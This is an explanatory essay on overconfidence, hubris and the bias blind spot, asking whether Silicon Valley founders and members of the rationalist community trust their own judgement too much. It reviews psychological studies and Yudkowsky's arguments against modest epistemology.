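# Hubris and self-belief among people who see themselves as highly rational: Silicon Valley founders and the rationalist community

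## What is being claimed, and about whom?

Overconfidence is trust in one's own judgement beyond what its accuracy justifies. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly by giving quizzes to ordinary people. Critics also accuse two groups of it whose members tend to think well of their own reasoning. The first is Silicon Valley founders, who start and lead companies meant to grow fast, usually with venture capital (money from investors who buy a share of a young firm). The second is the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong and whose members study errors in reasoning to make fewer of them. The movement is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes.

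The charge is roughly that people who see themselves as unusually rational come to trust themselves too much, and that this harms other people when they have money or power. In September 2026, the software engineer Duncan (2026) made a version of this charge in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describing a subculture that sees itself as "a community of people who think more clearly than everyone else", and whose alumni now staff artificial intelligence (AI) companies, safety institutes and the charities that fund them. The essay is a hostile portrait, which cannot establish that anyone's confidence exceeds their accuracy without measurements of both.

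### Three errors under one name

In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pointed out that researchers had been using one word for three different mistakes.

*Overestimation* is rating your own past or future performance too highly. Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts but actually sink closer to 55%.

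*Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you are better than other people. The stock example, which Collins also gives, is that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. This is less damning than it looks. If a few terrible drivers cause most of the crashes, then most drivers really are better than the mean, though no more than half can be better than the median driver. Moore and Healy therefore subtract any real advantage:

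overplacement = (the score you expect for yourself − the score you expect for the other person) − (your real score − their real score)

Someone who expects to beat a rival by 8 to 6 has overplaced by two points if both score 7, but was right if the score is 8 to 6. The *rationalist self-image* is the belief that one reasons better than most people, and many people who have never visited LessWrong hold it. It is also a belief about placement, and it may be true for some of them.

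*Overprecision* is being surer of your beliefs than their accuracy justifies. For example, when people answer many questions like "How long is the Nile?" by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, less than half of the ranges contain it, when 90% should.

The three errors do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each, some easy and some very hard. On the easy quizzes, the students averaged 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. On the hard ones, they averaged 0.71 and believed they had scored 1.50, so they overestimated their scores only on the hard quizzes. How they compared themselves with others followed the opposite pattern, as people tend to think they did better than others on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. In an earlier experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students about to take a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon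 put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average.

Their explanation needs no vanity at all. Before the quiz a student expects some score *m*. Afterwards she has a gut feeling *y* about how it went, which she knows to be unreliable, so her best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*, with α between 0 and 1

The less she trusts the evidence, the larger α is. Suppose she expected to score 5 on an easy quiz and everybody scored 9. With α at 0.25, she puts her own score at 8. She knows less about the others, so she uses a larger α for them, say 0.5, and puts their scores at 7. She has underestimated herself by one point and overplaced herself by one point. If everybody had scored 1 instead, the same calculation would have her guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others.

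If starting a company resembles a hard quiz, the model predicts that founders will overestimate their own chances but, if anything, rate themselves below rival founders. A survey showing that founders are too hopeful would therefore not show that they think themselves superior. The model explains little about overprecision, as its authors admit, although overprecision is the error that appears most persistently in experiments.

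### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of the claims you hold with 80% confidence should be true.

Suppose a woman answers ten questions and writes beside each answer how likely she thinks it is to be right. She is 50% sure of one, 60% sure of two, 70% sure of three and 80% sure of four, so her average confidence is 70%. Five of her answers, or 50%, are right, so her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

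That gap between confidence and accuracy is the figure usually reported, but ten questions are too few to measure it reliably. A perfectly calibrated person who was 70% sure of every answer would still get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. Luck would be a very unlikely explanation for getting only fifty right out of a hundred at the same confidence. An average can also hide errors that cancel, so a fuller test groups answers by stated confidence and checks, for example, whether about 80% of the answers held at 80% were right. A quiz full of trick questions will make almost anybody look overconfident, and the gap tends to shrink when researchers draw questions at random from a subject people know. A person can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, for example by tossing a coin on every true-or-false question and claiming 50% confidence.

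About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted ask for confidence question by question, as in the example above. A person who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone has overrated both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, so the 20-point gap combines the two errors. Asking her how many of the ten questions she got right measures overestimation alone.

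Asking people for ranges measures overprecision. Bernoster, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence, Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, asked Dutch students and French business owners for 90% ranges for ten quantities, including the diameter of the moon and the length of an elephant's pregnancy. The score was the number of misses minus one, since a calibrated person should miss one in ten. Bernoster and colleagues measured optimism separately because much research on founders had conflated the two. An optimist expects things to go well, whereas an overprecise person allows for too few ways they could go. A forecaster who is 99% sure of catastrophe can therefore be as overprecise as a founder who is 99% sure of getting rich. This matters for the rationalists, many of whom expect the worst from AI.

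Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence on a trivia quiz tells us anything about how somebody runs a company. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, had 135 American football fans forecast games twice, a week apart. The correlation between the two weeks was only 0.29 for overestimation and 0.21 for overplacement, but 0.49 for overprecision. For a personality trait such as extraversion, the correlation over a week is about 0.92. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled many measures from the same people and found a stable "core overconfidence" common to all three forms. Part of the dispute is about noise, because single questions measure anything badly and so lower the correlations, and Li and colleagues concede that they used single questions. Even if there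 is a common core, a trivia quiz is weak evidence about a particular person's business judgement, and forecasts about the business itself would be much better.

### When overconfidence becomes hubris

*Hubris* is inflated belief in one's own judgement, combined with power and dismissal of people who could correct that judgement. A student who is too sure of an answer about the Nile is overconfident, but hubris also requires the power to act on the error.

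Scholars of leadership make a similar distinction. *Hubristic Start-up Founders* (Sundermeier, Gersch and Freiling, 2020) treats hubris as a temporary state triggered by power. It distinguishes hubris from ordinary overconfidence, which is common among people with and without power, and from narcissism, a lasting trait with a constant hunger for admiration. In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, the psychiatrist Selten (2023) argues that the syndrome, which is not a recognised diagnosis, can develop after someone has held substantial power for a considerable time. Sadler-Smith, Akstinaite and colleagues stress in their review of the field, *Hubristic leadership*, that contempt for advice makes hubris hard to escape, because the leader makes over-ambitious decisions and then dismisses the people who notice.

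No quiz measures hubris, and observers usually diagnose it from outside, often after something has gone wrong, when stubbornness is easy to see. People tend to call the same stubbornness vision when the founder has succeeded. Sundermeier and colleagues complain that research on hubris has looked almost entirely for harm. Their interviews and two case studies suggested that hubristic founders probably fail more often overall but are good at winning commitment from investors and staff. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they are a reason not to make failure part of the definition of hubris.

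### The rationalists

The rationalist movement began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who ran a mailing list around 2001. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he often voiced frustration there that others could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, but failed. He then worked on making AI safe, progressed more slowly than he had hoped, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog called Overcoming Bias. LessWrong began in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts as its initial material.

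So from the start there was a judgement about how people rank as reasoners, namely that most reason badly about something important and a few can learn to do it better. Whether those few also learned to doubt themselves is a separate question.

In 2012 Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley to teach rationality skills in person. By CFAR's own count, about 1,900 people have attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer. CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet for a long time. When it announced new workshops in 2025, it asked people to call it "a" center instead of "the" center, to avoid presenting itself as the only authority on the subject.

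The rationalist community is small and has no clear boundary. In *My two cents on the rationality community*, Peng guessed in 2014 that it had 10,000 people or more, based on newsletter subscriptions, a crude measure. Many members also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

### Where founders and rationalists meet

The financial ties between the two groups are the easiest to document. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil start a conference on advanced AI at Stanford in 2006, and Thiel's foundation gave money to Yudkowsky's research group, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By June 2022 CFAR had received over $3.5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Center for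 Applied Rationality*. Most of those two funders' money came from the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years for the organisation that runs LessWrong.

CFAR also recalls workshop guests who settled in the Bay Area and went to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* credits rationalist blogs with an "outsized influence in Silicon Valley". Some of the people who took the warnings about AI most seriously went on to start companies that build it.

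But most founders are not rationalists. Venture investors back thousands of young American companies every year, while all the guests CFAR has ever had, founders or not, would fit in a large theatre. A founder who donates to a cause likes it but may not share its habits of mind. Elon Musk has supported institutions close to the rationalists. Yet when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, Musk called the affair a psy-op, as Duncan reports. So evidence about one group, such as a test of LessWrong readers or a founder's bankruptcy, is not evidence about the other.

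### The chain of claims

Put in order, the charge against both groups has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Seeing yourself as rational makes you surer of yourself.* One suspected route is the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less prone to biases than other people. It isn't enough to find that self-described rational people are confident, since good reasoners might have earned both the label and the confidence. Studying one's own errors could also lower confidence.
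2. *The people around you reward the confidence.* Investors might fund it and readers might admire it. The evidence here has to compare people of similar ability who differ in how sure they sound. It also has to separate two processes that Bernoster and colleagues distinguish: confident people may choose to become founders, or the life of a founder may make people confident. That is why they tested students who had not yet chosen a career.
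3. *The confidence exceeds the accuracy.* Only scored answers or scored forecasts can show this, and they should show which of the three errors is at work.
4. *Bad decisions follow.* A bad result is not enough. A founder who gives a company a 10% chance, tries anyway and fails has made no error of confidence. The evidence must suggest that a better-calibrated person in the same position would have chosen differently.

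An argument that needs all four of its parts to be true is weaker than it feels. If each part had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The parts probably support one another to some extent, which would raise that figure, but never above 80%.

They can also occur separately. A founder may be badly overconfident for reasons that have nothing to do with a rationalist self-image. Another may see the odds clearly and take a reckless gamble anyway, because the shares would be worth billions if it succeeded or because a competitor will go ahead regardless. And some people who sound absurdly sure of an unpopular view are right. Judging whether someone is well calibrated or hubristic takes a long record of their predictions, including the wrong ones, because a single success or failure proves neither.

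## Does seeing yourself as rational make you surer of yourself?

It might, but nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle it. Researchers would need to lead some people to see themselves as more rational, then compare how well their confidence matched their accuracy with the same measure in a control group. Psychologists have mostly studied a related question, the bias blind spot, which is people's belief that they are less biased than others. They have also tested whether clever people have larger blind spots and how people behave when they feel objective.

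### Bias in everyone else

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

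Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so that gap could have been accurate. Pronin and colleagues therefore asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85, but this one couldn't have been accurate, because a class can't on average be less biased than itself. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less biased than the other travellers.

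However, the students rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to these failings because they eventually notice them, for example when they miss a deadline. They add, from their own experience, that admitting to the planning fallacy doesn't stop you committing it again. A founder could likewise admit that her projects always run late and still expect to finish the next one on time.

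In another of their studies, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably. Most of the rest said their ratings were accurate, and a few said they had been too modest. Some were surely right, but if these students were typical of Stanford, at most 45 could be better than the median student, so at least 34 of the 79 were wrong.

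In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with 969 people across three experiments and again found a large blind spot. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because the new participants also rated themselves better than other people on ordinary shortcomings, which the Stanford students had not done. This difference was about a third of the size of the blind spot, so people may flatter themselves much more about failings they can't see than about those they can.

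### Searching your own thoughts

In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) attribute the blind spot to two habits. The first is naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. People who have this conviction respond to disagreement by looking for whatever is distorting the other person's view.

The second habit is that people who suspect themselves of bias look for it in their own thoughts, though they judge other people by their actions. Suppose a manager wonders whether she supports a colleague's plan only because she likes him. Biases mostly operate outside awareness, so when she searches her thoughts she finds no favouritism, only reasonable arguments for the plan, and she takes this as evidence that she is unbiased. But if a rival supported a friend's plan and said he had found no favouritism in his own thoughts, she would give his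 report much less weight and judge him by what he did.

If this is right, people who value careful reasoning may check their thoughts for bias more often than other people do, find none, and become surer of themselves each time. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross did not test this prediction, but it is the most specific account available of how seeing oneself as rational might produce overconfidence. It also suggests that people could avoid this by checking their record instead of their thoughts.

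The evidence for the introspection account is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2007 Pronin and Kugler asked people how they had arrived at their ratings. People said they relied more on looking inward when rating themselves and more on how people generally behave when rating others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) asked 404 Americans and Canadians the same questions. They said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they rated themselves. How much more people said they introspected about themselves than about others explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot, and did not reliably explain any of it after accounting for ability and open-mindedness. However, both studies relied on people's introspection about how they had made their ratings, which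 makes them odd tests of a theory that introspection is unreliable.

Vanity is also a poor explanation for the bias blind spot. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) gave 661 Americans a questionnaire covering 14 biases, along with other tests. People with larger blind spots were not noticeably more narcissistic, and they were no more likely to call themselves generally superior to others. In a further study, people with larger blind spots rated themselves higher than others at using a computer mouse but lower at juggling. Simple vanity would have raised both ratings. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that these people judge themselves without considering how others would do, which is close to Moore and Healy's explanation of overplacement on easy tasks.

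In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff offer a simpler theory in which the blind spot and several other biases share a cause. People process information in ways that fit their existing beliefs, including the belief that their own judgements are correct. Self-image matters more in this theory than in the introspection account. Someone who firmly believes that she reasons well should interpret more of what happens to her as confirming that belief, whether or not she introspects.

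### Are clever people worse?

People who see themselves as rational are often clever, so it matters whether cleverer people have a smaller blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich tested this in 2012 using classic reasoning errors such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate). Participants who scored higher on the SAT, the American university entrance test, or on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer had slightly larger blind spots. Participants who admitted to a bias were no better at avoiding it.

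West and colleagues found that ability doesn't reduce people's belief that they are immune to bias. They also say in their paper that more able people are less prone to most of the biases psychologists have studied. The *New Yorker* presented the result as evidence that clever people are more biased, and *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, corrected the magazine on this point.

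Scopelliti and colleagues found no consistent link between the blind spot and ability. Mandel and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, that measured ability with a reasoning test instead of remembered SAT scores. In the first, which used Scopelliti's 14 biases, participants rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.20 on a seven-point scale and the average survey respondent's at 4.73. In the second, the ratings were 4.36 and 4.84. The table gives the correlations between the blind spot and various measures of how people think. A positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to have larger blind spots.

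| Study | Measure | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopelliti and colleagues | SAT, verbal | 248 | 0.10 |
| | SAT, maths | 248 | −0.13 |
| | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 101 | −0.23 |
| | Saying that one enjoys hard thinking | 260 | 0.16 |
| | Describing oneself as open to experience | 98 | 0.33 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | Reasoning test | 653 | 0.20 |
| | Valuing open-minded thinking | 653 | 0.16 |
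| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | Reasoning test | 404 | 0.20 |
| | Valuing open-minded thinking | 404 | 0.19 |

These effects are too small to pick out an overconfident person by test scores. With a correlation of 0.2, someone of above-average ability has about a 56% chance of having an above-average blind spot, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Although the results conflict on ability, in both sets of studies people who say they enjoy hard thinking, are open to new ideas or value evidence against their own beliefs tend to have slightly larger blind spots. Those answers are much closer to a rationalist self-image than an SAT score is. But the findings are correlations, a few from small samples, and people who describe themselves generously on one questionnaire may do the same on the next. Scopelliti and colleagues warn against reading much into the weaker correlations,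 because when many are tested, a few will look significant by chance.

The blind spot is also a difference between two ratings, and ability affected a different one in each of Mandel's experiments. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased but rated others about the same as less able people did. In the second, they rated others as more biased but themselves about the same. Only the first result suggests that more able people trust themselves more, though the second suggests that they trust others less, which could still affect whether they take advice.

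### Is the confidence earned?

More able people might claim to be less biased because they really are less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by giving participants tasks that measured six biases. People who scored higher on the reasoning test were less prone to three of them: anchoring, judging a decision by its outcome, and accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. They were as prone as lower scorers to the other three, including taking credit for success.

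So more able people had some grounds for thinking well of themselves, but these did not seem to explain their larger blind spot. Mandel and colleagues examined the three biases where more able people were less biased, and found no sign that lower bias on a task accounted for any of the link between ability and the blind spot for that task. For five of the six biases, people who claimed more immunity were no less biased than others. The exception was the halo effect, where a pleasant or attractive person gets too much credit for other qualities.

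Mandel and colleagues reject the idea that the blind spot reflects real superiority. They are probably right about the large differences, but their test could have missed a modest amount of accurate self-knowledge. Each person saw only one version of each task, so their bias score came from comparing a single answer with the average answer of people who saw the other version, which makes the score very noisy. Scopelliti and colleagues used a better measure, a long, six-part test of decision-making, and also found that performance on it was unrelated to the blind spot, though with only 100 people.

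### How much comes from the wording?

Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask about it. Researchers typically tell participants that psychologists have found that people show some tendency, then ask whether the average person shows it and whether they show it themselves. A sensible participant says the average person does, because she has just read that people do. The statement tells her much less about herself, so it doesn't settle how she should answer the second question.

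This account predicts that most people will rate others above the middle of the scale and that ratings of oneself will vary more. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants put others above the midpoint and 50% put themselves there. Students in the original Stanford survey rated one of their parents about as unbiased as themselves. This also fits the account, because a statement about people in general is little guide to somebody you know well.

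However, Mandel and colleagues never tested whether changing the wording would shrink the blind spot. People's ratings of themselves might vary more because they know more about themselves, and a real illusion of immunity would also put fewer people above the midpoint. The wording also can't easily explain the Stanford students who denied their bias after reading a description of it, because that description applied to them as much as to anyone.

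Newer work points to a different influence, which is whether people like the person they compare themselves with. Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone I don't like is biased*, asked people to rate themselves, the average respondent and somebody they knew personally. People thought themselves no less biased than a person they liked, but considerably less biased than a person they disliked. A statement about people in general can't explain that difference, since participants knew both people well. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans each thought themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents, though they can't all be right about their opponents.

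Walker and colleagues studied ordinary partisans, but their result suggests how self-trust might work in a close community. Members who like and admire one another may assume their friends are as unbiased as they believe themselves to be, and see bias mainly in outsiders. They would then feel open to criticism because they argue with one another all the time, even though criticism from outside has little effect on them.

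### Feeling objective

The evidence so far comes from what people say about themselves. In *I think it, therefore it's true*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) tested how feeling objective affects what people do. They prompted some participants to think about their own objectivity before judging job applicants. These participants discriminated more by gender than the others did. The effect was strongest among people who endorsed stereotypes about women, or whom the researchers had covertly led to think of such stereotypes.

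Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation is that people who feel objective treat a thought as valid because they are the ones having it. Managers who vaguely feel that a woman wouldn't suit a job might normally distrust that feeling, but they may act on it if they have just been reminded of how objective they are. On this theory, feeling objective makes people trust the hunches they already have, so it would do much more harm to people with wrong hunches than to people with accurate ones.

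Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the first link in the charge against founders and rationalists, because it changes participants' self-image. But the evidence is weaker because the result hasn't replicated reliably. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated the second of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments with male students in Japan and found no significant effects. The researchers suggest that the participants' sense of power, or how long the prompt's effect lasted, might explain the difference. Even if so, a brief prompt that works only under certain conditions can't support a general claim about people who see themselves as rational.

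A related experiment on age discrimination gives the idea some indirect support. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, researchers encouraged some participants to treat applicants equally. Participants who had first been prompted to think of themselves as objective still preferred the younger applicant, but the encouragement led them to say that age had mattered less to their decision and expertise more. The introspection account would predict roughly this gap between their choices and their explanations.

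None of these experiments measured confidence. Someone may act on a prejudice without being any surer of it, and discriminating in an imaginary hiring decision is very different from misjudging when an AI system will be safe to release.

### Numbers and politics

Reasoning skill may also make people better at defending what they already believe. Yudkowsky has warned rationalists that learning about biases can do this by giving them objections to use against other people's arguments. The best-known evidence for the general idea comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a paper by Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic that first circulated in 2013.

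Researchers showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the table described a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The large number 223 makes the cream look effective, but about 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so patients did better without it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels reversed, so that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

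Two further groups saw the same figures presented as the effect of banning concealed handguns on crime in various cities. This time, Democrats did better when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and Republicans did better when the figures showed that it increased crime. Participants who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for those who were less good with numbers.

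Kahan and colleagues think that the table suggests the wrong answer to everyone at first glance, and that only numerate people can do the calculation that corrects it. They think numerate people make this effort only when they dislike the first answer. Participants may instead have been using what they already believed about guns. If you have good reasons to think that a ban reduces crime, it isn't necessarily irrational to check a table more carefully when it seems to show the opposite. But people on both sides can reason this way and move further apart after looking at the same table.

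The finding that skill makes the problem worse has not held up well. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. This agrees with older research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own side. Among university students, that bias has very little relation to intelligence, and several studies found zero correlation.

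A zero correlation still suggests that more intelligent people are about as partial as everyone else on questions where they have taken a side. They also have more reason to think they are impartial, because they make fewer errors of many kinds and could reasonably infer that they make fewer errors of every kind.

### The missing experiment

Only one of these results compares the blind spot with calibration. As part of the long decision-making test, Scopelliti and colleagues had 100 people answer 34 general-knowledge questions and state their confidence in each answer. The correlation between the blind spot and how closely confidence matched accuracy was 0.06. Taken at face value, this means that people who thought themselves unusually free of bias were no worse calibrated than others.

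That is only weak evidence against the charge. With 100 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.14 and 0.25, a range that includes effects as large as most of those in the table above. The score also treats underconfidence and overconfidence alike, so it can't show whether people with large blind spots tend towards one or the other. And believing that you are less biased than the average American is only part of a rationalist self-image.

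The same researchers did find a link between blind spots and taking advice. They asked 178 people to guess the weight of 30 household objects from pictures, showed them another person's guess, and let them revise their own. People with small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the other guess, and people with large ones, who believed themselves less biased, moved about 16%, so both groups largely ignored the advice. This may matter more for hubris than the calibration score does, because dismissing advice is part of the definition of hubris. However, a stranger's guess about the weight of a household object is not much like a warning from an experienced colleague.

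A direct test would not be hard to run. In the last of their original studies, Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a bogus test of social intelligence, then randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. The students believed the scores. Those with high scores rated the test as far more valid than those with low scores did, and on average the students saw more bias in their partner's rating than in their own. Researchers could do the same with a bogus test of rationality, then ask everyone for 90% ranges on unrelated questions. Random assignment would make the two groups equally able on average, so if the people told they were unusually rational gave narrower ranges and missed the right answer more often, their self-image would be the cause.

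The experiment needs the unrelated questions because people who have just been told that they reason well will naturally rate themselves above others, which would only show that they believed the researcher. For the charge to hold, they would have to become surer about other things, such as the length of the Nile or the prospects of a company. The effect would probably be small, so the experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the scale of the effects above.

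Even a well-run version would only test the effect of a psychologist's compliment over an afternoon, whereas a founder or a rationalist may spend ten years among people who treat good judgement as the thing that sets them apart. To study the effect of that longer exposure, researchers would have to measure newcomers' calibration when they joined and again years later, and compare them with similar people who didn't join.

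## What do rationalists teach about trusting your own judgement?

Rationalists teach newcomers to doubt their own judgement, but also that a careful outsider can sometimes see that the experts are wrong. These lessons are hard to combine, because anyone who decides the experts are wrong has to rely on the judgement she has learned to doubt. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known texts on both lessons.

### Learning to doubt yourself

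Rationalists teach people to doubt their own judgement mostly through the habits of stating beliefs as probabilities, betting on them and keeping score. Only tests can show whether these habits make rationalists better calibrated than other people.

Rationalists also warn that people can turn knowledge of biases against their opponents. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should be equally sceptical of everyone, including herself. She answered that this was great and that she would use it all the time. Someone who has learned that experts are overconfident can use this to dismiss any expert she dislikes, while still trusting the ones she agrees with. Yudkowsky therefore tries never to mention overconfidence to an audience without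 first explaining this danger.

He has little patience for humility that changes nothing. In a passage that Econlib (2007) quotes, he asks people not to confess to being as flawed as he is "unless you can tell me what you plan to do about it". This is sensible, but it leads towards the other lesson, because people who have worked for years on their flaws will expect to have fewer of them than people who haven't tried. They may be right, though in Mandel's experiments people who claimed to be less biased mostly weren't.

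One of Yudkowsky's losing bets shows how keeping score can help. Physicists had predicted a particle called the Higgs boson, and experiments had ruled out 90% of the masses it might have. He bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find it. Suppose the odds that the physicists were right had been 9 to 1 before the search. If the particle existed and all the masses were equally likely, the search so far had a 10% chance of missing it. If it didn't exist, the search would find nothing. The odds would therefore have fallen to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%, so the bet was bad only if the physicists had deserved more trust than 9 to 1. Yudkowsky doubted that they did, because he had been reading attacks on string theory, a more speculative part of physics. The particle turned up in the remaining 10%. He writes in *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017) that he then trusted physicists more and stopped making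 bets like that one.

### The argument against modesty

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues that outsiders can sometimes know better than experts. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he calls the view he opposes *modest epistemology*. On this view, you shouldn't expect to do better than other people, because you could easily be deluding yourself. The software developer Hal Finney held a strong version of it. He thought the average opinion of humanity was usually a better guide than his own judgement, so he departed from the majority view only for very good reasons.

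There is a good argument for being modest about your own judgement. When two people disagree, each thinks the other is wrong, so neither can tell from the disagreement alone who is right. If half of a group are 90% sure that a claim is true and the other half are 90% sure that it is false, their average confidence is 90% but only half of them are right.

Yudkowsky argues that how far you should defer to others depends on the field, and especially on whether people who notice an error can gain by correcting it. Thousands of well-paid traders look for mistakes in the share prices of large companies. A trader who sees that a price is too low buys the shares, which makes her money and pushes the price up until the mistake is gone. So if you think you have spotted a mistake they all missed, you are probably wrong.

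Houses differ from shares because traders can bet that a share price will fall, but nobody can bet against a particular house. If enough optimists want to live in a booming town, house prices there can stay too high even when many investors know it. An ordinary buyer could correctly judge that a house is overpriced, though she couldn't get rich from knowing it.

Errors can also last when correcting them takes several people who each have other goals. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, researchers want citations and funders want prestige, so nobody carries out a project that would save many lives but bring neither. An altruistic researcher couldn't fix this alone because she would still need a funder, and an altruistic funder would still need a researcher.

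This removes one reason for assuming that the experts in such a field are right, which is that somebody would already have corrected their mistakes. An outsider still needs evidence that the experts are wrong.

Yudkowsky also objects that modesty discards information. A strictly modest person judges her reliability by that of everyone who thinks they reason well, and ignores whatever sets her apart from them, such as training or a good record. He points out that most dreamers don't know they are dreaming. If you judged only by how often people in general are right when they believe they are awake, you would have to conclude there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep now. This argument counts against a strict rule, but few people hold one. A moderate could accept it and still think that most people give too little weight to how often others who felt equally sure were wrong.

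### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is his claim, in a draft paper from early 2013, that Japan's central bank was damaging the economy by creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan's slump might have had other causes, such as an ageing population or heavy regulation. John had also seen him side with outsiders on the causes of obesity and be badly wrong.

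Yudkowsky bases his answer on incentives. Only the Bank of Japan controls Japan's money supply, and its governors receive no bonus when the economy grows. Investors who notice a mistake can't correct it, and they can't profit from it because share prices already reflect the bad policy. So a costly error could last for years.

He had read economists who disagreed with the Bank, chiefly the blogger Scott Sumner, watched whose predictions came true, and followed the arguments as well as he could. He hadn't worked out a better policy himself. He compares judging between economists to picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it.

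Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank got a new governor and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that Japan's economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%, adjusted for inflation, and he treats this as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from the fall during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend. The new policy also aimed at 2% inflation, which Japan did not sustain until at least 2022. Barnett doesn't think creating more money was a mistake, and some readers replied that the Bank of Japan hadn't created enough. If they are right, Yudkowsky's preferred policy was never tried, so the example can't show that he knew better than the Bank. This error would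 have been much harder to make if Yudkowsky had written down beforehand which statistic should change and by how much.

Even a real success would have been weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky concedes that governments mostly try policies that already have respectable support, and Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. One reader of the chapter imagined someone who proposes 50 policies. Governments adopt ten of them, and eight of those work. The adopted policies have an 80% success rate, but if 30 of the 40 untried ones were foolish, at most 18 of the 50 were any good.

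### How often the book allows it

Yudkowsky expects people to overrule the experts only rarely. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says that most people will improve on their civilisation's knowledge between zero and two times in their lives, and only after years of work. He considers anyone who claims more than ten such improvements a crackpot. About once a year, a person might combine existing ideas into a better solution to a personal problem. Taking a side in an existing dispute between experts should be much more common.

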